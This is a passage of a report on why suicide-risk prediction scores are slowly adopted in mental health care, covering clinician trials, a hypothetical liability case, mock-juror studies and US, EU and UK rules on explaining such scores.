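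Staffing was a problem too. Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who did not respond. In Kline-Simon and colleagues' analysis of the Network's model, the extra work depends on where a health system sets the threshold, how it handles repeated alerts and how many of the patients its clinicians have already identified. They argue that without estimates of these factors, it will be hard to design a system for responding to alerts. Explaining each patient's score would not change any of the three.

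### The same information, with and without an interruption

The VA could order its staff to respond, but clinicians at Vanderbilt were free to ignore the alert, so the trial there by Walsh and colleagues gives a better idea of what makes clinicians act voluntarily. Its 71 clinicians received alerts at 596 of 7,732 visits. They decided to assess suicide risk at 42% of visits where the alert was a pop-up and 4% where it was only an icon.

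The tenfold difference came from whether clinicians had to look for the score, not from how opaque it was. Clinicians who hovered over the icon opened exactly the same pop-up that the other group saw automatically, with the same score and the same amount of explanation.

Reviewers also compared the notes with those from the same clinics a year earlier, for patients with similar predicted risk:

| Visits by patients with raised scores | Share with a documented suicide assessment |
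|---|---|
| The year before, no alert | 8% |
| Icon only | 4% |
| Pop-up | 22% |

The icon did no better than no alert. This should worry anyone who plans to put supporting evidence in a side panel, because most clinicians would probably never open it.

Clinicians typed 40 comments into the alert. In 32 of these, they wrote about whether they had screened the patient or what the screening had found. In 4 they objected that the alert was inappropriate for the patient, and in 2 they said that the screening would wait. Requests for the reasons behind the score were not a main theme. But there were only 40 comments from 596 visits, and clinicians usually dismissed the pop-up without explanation. Some may have dismissed it because they didn't know what the score was based on.

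The trial has other limits as a guide to adoption. The researchers designed the alerts with neurologists and trained the clinics beforehand, which most hospitals buying a product would not do as thoroughly. The trial also ran for only six months. Vanderbilt University Medical Center notes that frequent pop-ups could lead to alert fatigue, and in earlier testing only one in 23 flagged patients later reported suicidal thoughts. A clinician who has asked 20 patients about suicide without result may start closing the window out of habit.

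### Predicting crises in Birmingham

Clinicians may accept a complex model if it helps them manage their own caseload. *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used the records of a mental health service in Birmingham, England, to estimate whether a patient would have a crisis in the next 28 days. Like the Dutch model at GGzE, it added up the results of many small decision trees. It identified 58% of crises at a specificity of 85%.

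The researchers then gave its predictions to clinicians for six months. The clinicians found them useful in 64% of cases, either for managing their caseload or for reducing the risk of a crisis. When GGzE's clinicians were shown the results of a similar kind of model, they insisted on knowing the reasons for them. One explanation is that the Birmingham clinicians received predictions about patients they could look up and phone, while the Dutch clinicians were judging a model they had not yet used.

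A favourable rating during a study is much weaker evidence of adoption than the VA's figures. To use such a model routinely, a health service must pay for the software, connect it to live records and assign someone to read the list every week. The Birmingham clinicians' ratings don't show whether a service would think that worthwhile. NICE's advice against prediction would not directly prevent routine use, because the guideline covers suicide and repeated self-harm, while the model predicts crises of every kind.

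### LLMs and automatic notes

LLMs are harder to understand than any of these models, but clinicians have adopted them faster. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 survey of practitioners, 56% of psychologists had used AI tools in their work during the past year, up from 29% in 2024. Any delay in adopting LLMs was short, at least for general office work.

The tools that spread most quickly in hospitals are AI note-takers, which record and transcribe a consultation and draft a clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 American health systems, and all had started to adopt such a tool. 53% reported a high degree of success with AI for clinical documentation. Many had also introduced risk prediction, for example to detect sepsis early, but only 38% reported high success with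 it.

Few clinicians could explain how an LLM chose the words of a draft note. The usual explanation for why they accept this is that they remember the conversation and can check the note against it. They can check the output of electrocardiogram software in a similar way, but not a predicted 90-day suicide risk.

But clinicians don't always check a note just because they can, and the tool saves time partly because they don't go over every sentence. They may notice an invented symptom, but a missing remark about suicidal thoughts is harder to spot because nothing on the page points to it, especially after eight other patients. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment had the patient's history in front of them and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

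Poon and colleagues' results for medical imaging also weaken the explanation that black-box scores delay adoption. A radiologist can compare the software's finding with the scan, so under this explanation imaging tools should do as well as note-taking tools. Ninety per cent of the health systems had introduced imaging tools at least partly, but the tools had limited success with diagnosis.

Time explains the difference at least as well. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 visits a year. If a risk score flags 5% of them and each flag requires a 20-minute assessment, the assessments would take clinicians about 167 hours. A tool that saves three minutes of typing per visit would save them 500 hours. Clinicians benefit from the saved time every day, whereas the flags benefit a few patients whom nobody can identify, because there is no record of a suicide attempt that didn't happen.

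AI note-taking tools save time and produce notes that are easy to check, so we can't tell from their success which advantage matters more. A tool with only one of these advantages would provide better evidence. A dated timeline of a patient's history, with links to the original notes, would have both. A list of reasons attached to a risk flag would add reading, and clinicians could only partly check it. They could confirm that a discharge happened, but not that the patient has a 5% risk. The spread of AI notes is therefore weak evidence that showing reasons would increase the adoption of risk scores.

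Less routine uses of LLMs are further from adoption. *Large language models for the mental health community* (2025), an opinion article, lists technical costs, gaps in people's knowledge of the technology, bias and unrepresentative data among the obstacles, and recommends interpretable decision support as part of the remedy. The list is reasonable, but the article proposes how to introduce LLMs and doesn't measure how much each obstacle has delayed their adoption.

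### Ranking the barriers

Surveys and project records differ on what hinders adoption, so the table shows their findings separately. It ranks eight barriers by how strong the evidence is that each has stopped or slowed the use of risk scores.

| Barrier | Evidence from actual projects | Evidence from opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Vanderbilt's randomised trial: 42% against 4% with the same information | Clinicians complain of too many alerts |
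| Accuracy | England's guideline rejects prediction tools after self-harm, but the VA adopted a weak predictor | 77% of American health systems blame immature AI tools |
| Staffing | VA coordinators and HealthPartners case managers struggled to reach patients | Clinicians worry about the extra work |
| Opacity | GGzE's clinicians objected, and the developers changed their plans | Over 94% of surveyed clinicians wanted the reasons |
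| Liability | Vanderbilt consulted its lawyers first, and the trial went ahead | Came up in all ten focus groups in Massachusetts |
| Cost | No clear case among these projects | 47% of American health systems cite it |
| Regulation | No clear case among these projects | 40% of American health systems cite it |
| Privacy | No clear case among these projects | 67% of American psychologists worry about data breaches |

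The figures for health systems are from Poon and colleagues, and the figure for psychologists is from the American Psychological Association's survey. All of these figures concern AI in general. Poon and colleagues' respondents were describing their own organisations' efforts, so their answers are better evidence than a clinician's reaction to an imaginary tool, but they are still opinions about causes. "Immature tools" is also a broad complaint that could include opacity as well as errors and poor connections to the record system.

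Workflow comes first because it is the only barrier that researchers have varied at random while keeping the score the same. But the trial measured whether clinicians responded to an alert their hospital had already installed. A hospital deciding whether to install one may care more about accuracy, cost or the law. Washington's pilot had a similar problem at an earlier step, because some clinicians never switched the display on.

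Accuracy is hard to rank among the barriers to adoption. It is the only one that has led a national body to advise against the whole approach, which is a more serious obstacle than a badly designed alert. But the VA's experience shows that a health system may go ahead anyway if it thinks extra contact will help its patients.

Staffing ranks below accuracy because the evidence for it comes from interviews with people who did the work and has no comparison group. The VA eventually got staff to attempt contact with 99% of the veterans on its lists, so a determined organisation can overcome much of the problem. But the VA limited its lists to 0.1% of patients. With the Network's 95th-percentile cutoff, the same clinics would have had far more people to call.

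Opacity ranks in the middle of the barriers to adoption, and the evidence for ranking it higher is almost entirely what clinicians say they want. Surveys probably exaggerate its importance, because respondents give up nothing by asking for reasons. In the two American pilots, where clinicians had to fit the flags into a working day, hidden predictors were one complaint among several.

The projects don't rule out opacity as a cause of delay either, because none of them gave some clinics an explained score and others the bare score, and then counted how many in each group kept using it. The VA could require its clinicians to use its score, and Vanderbilt's clinicians had helped to design the alert. Therapists in a private practice choosing a product are under no such pressure and had no part in the design, and they might well turn down a score that they can't explain.

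Black-box scores may also make other barriers worse. A VA clinician who receives a patient's name has to search the record for gaps in care, and a list of the entries behind the score could shorten that search, even if the clinician trusted the model no more than before. A bare score can also leave a clinician afraid to ignore a warning they can't assess, so a hospital trying to reduce its staff's fear of being sued might end up displaying reasons too.

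## Who is answerable for a decision made with a risk score

Showing the reasons for a risk score might reassure clinicians who fear being sued over a flag, but it would protect them only if courts accepted those reasons as a defence. Courts decide who was at fault after a death or injury, while regulators decide beforehand what software hospitals may use and what they must tell people about it. A few of the regulators' rules require reasons.

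### A phone call nobody made

Suppose Ruth, 52, sees a therapist for depression at an outpatient clinic. On Monday the clinic's software estimates her risk of a suicide attempt in the next 90 days at 6% and flags her. The clinic expects therapists to phone flagged patients within two working days. Ruth's therapist saw her last week, thought she was improving, and doesn't phone. Ruth dies by suicide nine days later, and her husband sues.

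According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a malpractice claimant in the United States or Germany has to prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. The therapist plainly owed Ruth a duty. Whether the therapist breached it depends on what a reasonably careful clinician would have done.

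A 6% score doesn't settle whether the therapist is answerable, but she skipped a step in the clinic's procedure, and that counts against her. She might argue that careful colleagues skip it too, as clinicians usually did in the Washington pilot. That defence would help her by making the clinic look careless.

Causation may be the husband's biggest problem. Courts usually ask whether the patient would probably have lived if the clinician had acted properly. If prompt calls prevent a fifth of the deaths that would otherwise happen, the chance that a call would have saved Ruth is 20%, which is too low to meet that test. Many American states let claimants recover some damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, but English courts have refused to allow this in negligence claims.

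*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* proposes dividing responsibility according to who controlled the source of the failure and could have prevented it. Developers would answer for design, validation and misleading claims. Hospitals would answer for choosing the software, testing it locally, training staff and deciding who responds to alerts, and clinicians for their judgement about the patient. This is a proposal and not settled law, but it separates several versions of Ruth's case that look the same from outside:

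| What happened | Who would mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The therapist saw the flag and gave it no thought | Therapist |
| She checked the record and noted a sound reason for not phoning | Possibly nobody |
| She was off sick and nobody else received her flags | Hospital |
| The threshold produced more flags than the staff could phone | Hospital |
| An update stopped the software displaying flags | Developer, and the hospital if it ran no checks |
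| The model misread a note and scored Ruth too low to flag | Developer, and the hospital if it never tested the model on its own patients |

Hospitals don't always divide responsibility this way. Hummel and colleagues write that clinicians in GGzE's planned pilot will "remain fully responsible" for assessment and decisions, although the institution builds the model and will decide how to use it. Clinicians also tend to expect to be held responsible. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault" if a colleague trusted the machine and lost a patient.

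The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims against developers easier. It covers software and recognises psychological harm. A court may presume that a product is defective if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claims that a clinician or hospital was careless still depend on national law. The European Commission had proposed a directive to help people bring such claims over AI, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

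### The same case with reasons on the screen

Suppose the screen had listed three facts under Ruth's score: an overdose in March, a discharge from hospital 12 days ago, and a new prescription for three months' supply of a drug that is dangerous in overdose.

These reasons could help the therapist. If she knew that the March overdose was an accident with a painkiller, she could have written that down, and any colleague could have checked it. If the flag had come without reasons, she could have written only that Ruth had seemed better.

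If all three facts were true, the list would make the therapist's position worse. Her lawyer could have called a bare flag a weak signal, since about 19 in 20 flagged patients make no attempt. Ruth's husband could now argue that the therapist had a specific warning, and the software's log might show the minute she opened the list. Predictability matters a great deal in some countries. *Notes on psychiatrist liability around the world regarding suicide* describes Italian psychiatrists as having a "position of guarantee" towards patients, under which failing to prevent an event can count as causing it.

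The list might also help the husband prove causation. If Ruth died by taking the new drug, he could argue that a therapist who phoned about the prescription would have asked someone to take the spare tablets away. That argument is more plausible than the claim that a general call would have saved her.

A bare flag isn't a safe alternative for the therapist, because the three facts were in Ruth's record anyway and the husband's lawyer would ask why the therapist didn't look. The list makes it possible to prove that she saw facts she should perhaps have found herself, which matters most when a busy clinician could reasonably have missed them.

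The European viewpoint recommends that clinicians record why they followed or overrode an AI output in high-stakes decisions, including those about suicide risk, admission and discharge. A sentence of explanation would be their best protection. But requiring clinicians to justify only their overrides would push them towards following the AI's flags. Most of the 254 psychiatrists in an Italian survey cited by the viewpoint said they already practised defensively because of legal pressure. Hospital clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' focus groups worried about not admitting a patient labelled high-risk who then attempted suicide.

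### A flag followed wrongly

Suppose instead that the therapist phones, gets no answer and sends the police, and a hospital holds Ruth for three days. The score was high only because someone had entered another patient's overdose in her record. Ruth, who was never suicidal, sues.

Showing the reasons helps Ruth here. She could have corrected the mistake in one sentence if anyone had read her the entry, and a therapist who saw the entry and didn't ask her about it would have trouble defending herself. If the therapist saw only a flag, she could say she had no way to spot the mistake. A court would then have reason to look more closely at the hospital, which kept the faulty record and gave the therapist a score she couldn't check.

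Neither version justifies the detention. The viewpoint argues that risk scores should never become "warrants for restriction", because false positives can lead to coercion and stigma. To detain someone, a clinician needs grounds from an assessment of that person, which a 6% score does not provide.

### What mock jurors think

There was little American case law on clinical AI in 2026, according to *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, a page by Sermo, a company that runs a network for doctors. Most of the evidence on these questions therefore comes from experiments in which people read about an invented lawsuit, usually in radiology.

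In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults two such cases. A radiologist missed a brain bleed in one and a chest abnormality in the other, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The percentages come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells imaging software. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when the AI had caught it. The gap was smaller for the chest case, at 63.5% against 78.7%.

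Telling participants about the AI's mistakes removed the penalty. When they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. This suggests that Ruth's therapist should tell the jury the flag's positive predictive value. Jurors may be even more lenient about a flag that is not followed by an attempt in 19 of 20 patients. The husband's lawyer could reply that the clinic knew this and still decided that a 6% risk was worth a phone call.

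Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result can also affect whether people blame the radiologist for an error. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

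Mental health services could copy this by having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the score. This would work at appointments where the clinician is assessing the patient anyway, but it wouldn't help with patients like Ruth, whom the clinician would not have assessed that week without the flag.

Tacconelli and colleagues asked whether following AI advice is safer than rejecting it. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. In randomly assigned versions of the story, the AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The researchers included German doctors because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

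| What the doctor did | 1,202 US adults | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give standard care | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected advice to give standard care | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted advice to give non-standard care | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give non-standard care | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought least of the doctor who rejected advice to give standard care. When the advice was to give unusual care, their opinion of the doctor did not differ significantly based on whether the doctor accepted it. A flag that prompts a phone call or the Columbia questions resembles advice to give standard care, so these results are unfavorable to Ruth's therapist. They would not help a clinician who used a score to justify something unusual, such as discharging a patient early.

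The differences are modest, and every average was above the midpoint of 4. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which Ruth's husband would struggle to prove. None of these experiments concerned suicide or varied whether the AI gave reasons, so we don't know how jurors would treat a therapist who had seen the AI's reasons.

### Little guidance from professional bodies

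A court deciding what a careful clinician would do might look to professional guidance, but some of the most relevant organisations have not addressed risk scores. The Society for Digital Mental Health's *Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) calls for clinical validation, shared transparency standards and human oversight of AI in care, but it is about chatbots and other generative tools. The International Association for Suicide Prevention has a taskforce on AI, and its page *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* names accountability among the questions AI raises. The taskforce plans to write position statements, but the page takes no position on scores.

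These bodies could set out how quickly someone should respond to a flag, who covers for an absent clinician, and when a clinician may decide not to act. That would give the clinicians interviewed by Yarborough and colleagues the clear limits they asked for.

### When American software must show its basis

Whether a developer has to deal with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on whether its software counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition. The FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four conditions:

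- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

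Of the rules discussed here, the fourth condition comes closest to requiring that a score show its evidence. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by naming the inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends showing the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. Developers may use other methods that allow an independent review.

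Two of the FDA's examples show how strict this test can be. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device, partly because clinicians can't see which variables most influenced its suggestions. Software that ranks depression treatments for a patient also remains a device, because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. On this reading, the Washington flag would probably have failed the test if a company had sold it, because it gave no reasons for an individual patient's score.

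The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. The biggest change for risk scores is the removal of a sentence from the 2022 version. Under that sentence, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) quote in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, any software that gave a risk score for a specific health condition failed the third condition. The FDA has not accepted that scores meet that condition, but it will not enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a score for future heart problems based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw this policy at any time.

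The tolerance doesn't extend to urgent decisions, so the same heart score remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output. In 2022 it treated urgency as part of the third condition, and in 2026 it moved most of that discussion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged, and that it still hasn't defined "time-critical".

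The FDA's guidance has no example about suicide, so a developer has to argue by analogy. A 90-day suicide score resembles a score the FDA tolerates, which estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A smartphone system that predicts suicide attempts in the coming week is closer to software that uses daily readings to predict hospital stays for heart failure, which the FDA treats as a device. The wording on the screen may also matter. "Consider a suicide assessment" is a recommendation, while "phone this patient today" is more like the stroke and sepsis alarms that the FDA regulates.

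A score that fails the conditions isn't banned, but the FDA may regulate the software as a device, which can include review before sale. Developers in the US can therefore either show clinicians the basis for a score or accept device regulation.

A developer that displays its evidence can sell a score without the FDA checking its accuracy, while a developer whose score is better tested but doesn't show its evidence has to go through the agency. People who put accuracy first have good reason to dislike this arrangement. The FDA asks developers of exempt software to describe their validation studies, but it leaves clinicians to judge them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists a lack of validation among the factors that can make software a device.

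The FDA also assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely on it less. Cooley notes that the agency's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. In a more relevant study, the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, a list of the patient's details did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. The guidance suggests testing whether clinicians can use the display. Such a test could show that they understand the reasons, but not that the reasons are faithful to the model.

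### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Software can be high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must check before sale, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in the first group. A model that a hospital builds for its own patients, as GGzE did, may fall outside that group, because device law lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without the outside check.

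*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer of a suicide score is normally the hospital. A manual that explains what a 6% score means, how accurate it is and which patients it suits could meet much of this duty. The developer must describe any system features that help to explain the output, but the article doesn't explicitly require a list of reasons for every score.

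According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Under the text published by activeMind.legal, they must also be able to disregard or override the output. A therapist could do all of this without knowing why the software flagged Ruth.

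Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

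The duties on medical devices may shrink before then. The regulation lets the Commission limit requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equal protection. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission's proposed reform of device law, would also amend the Act's list of product laws. The EU has already changed that list for machinery, so most of the high-risk duties will apply to machines through machinery law instead (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

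Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives patients a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or rights.

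The right covers only Annex III systems, so it excludes a suicide score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. But Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. The right might cover an alert that ranked patients in an emergency department, or a score that determined who qualified for a public crisis service, but it probably would not cover the flag in Ruth's clinic.

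AlgoSoc, a research programme, points to another gap. A developer can argue that an Annex III system only does preparatory work for a human assessment, which would take it out of the high-risk category and remove the patient's right to an explanation. Developers of suicide scores can't easily use this exception, because the Act always classes an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

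Article 86 was not among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so patients may have little to rely on before then.

### Data-protection rulings on scoring

Two EU Court of Justice judgments on credit scores may matter more to patients than the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

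A hospital whose staff always did what a suicide score indicated could have the same problem, even with a clinician's name on every decision. Ruth's clinic is in a better position because the therapist was free to disagree, and did. The position is less clear for a list like the HealthPartners one, because case managers assessed the people on it but the software alone determined who was left off. A patient left off the list would have to argue that missing an extra phone call is a significant effect.

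If a decision counts as automated, the patient can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the Court ruled on what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. That kind of explanation is close to the what-if panels that Babic and colleagues favour.

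The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a merely plausible explanation of a risk score, such as a paragraph in which an LLM gives reasons that may not have determined the score. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interest in secrecy against the interest in an explanation.

### The position in the UK

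The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its device regulations have no equivalent of the FDA's rule on independent review. National Health Service safety standards require both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation using it to identify and record its hazards. These standards put some responsibility on the manufacturer and hospital before anything goes wrong, but they don't require reasons for each patient's score.

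The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. People subject to a significant decision of this kind can ask for information about it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for such decisions when they use health data. UK courts can take account of the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but don't have to follow them.

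In English negligence law, a clinician has a defence if a responsible body of professional opinion would have supported the decision and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. If Ruth had come to hospital after harming herself, NICE's advice against relying on risk tools would help the therapist defend her decision to ignore the score. The therapist would still need to have assessed Ruth's needs properly.

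Human rights law can hold hospitals to a stricter standard. In *Rabone v Pennine Care*, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that a hospital had breached a voluntary inpatient's right to life by letting her go home on leave, during which she killed herself. An expert had put her risk of suicide at about 5% on the first day and higher after that, which the Court considered a real risk. A lawyer might compare this with a 5% flag from a risk score, although a 5% risk spread over 90 days is less than 0.06% a day, the flag usually concerns attempts rather than deaths, and a hospital has much less control over an outpatient.

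The rules differ in who is entitled to reasons, and in whether anyone is:

| Rule | What it requires | Who is entitled to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device regulation | A basis that the clinician can review | The clinician, for each recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Interpretable output and staff able to override it | Nobody, for an individual score |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation after the decision | The patient, for Annex III uses only |
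| EU data-protection law | An explanation of how the software used the person's data | The patient, if the decision was in effect automated |
| UK data-protection law | Information and human intervention on request | The patient, if no human was meaningfully involved |

Only the American exemption requires developers to show the reasons for a score to the person who decides whether to phone the patient. A developer can avoid this requirement by having its score regulated as a device.
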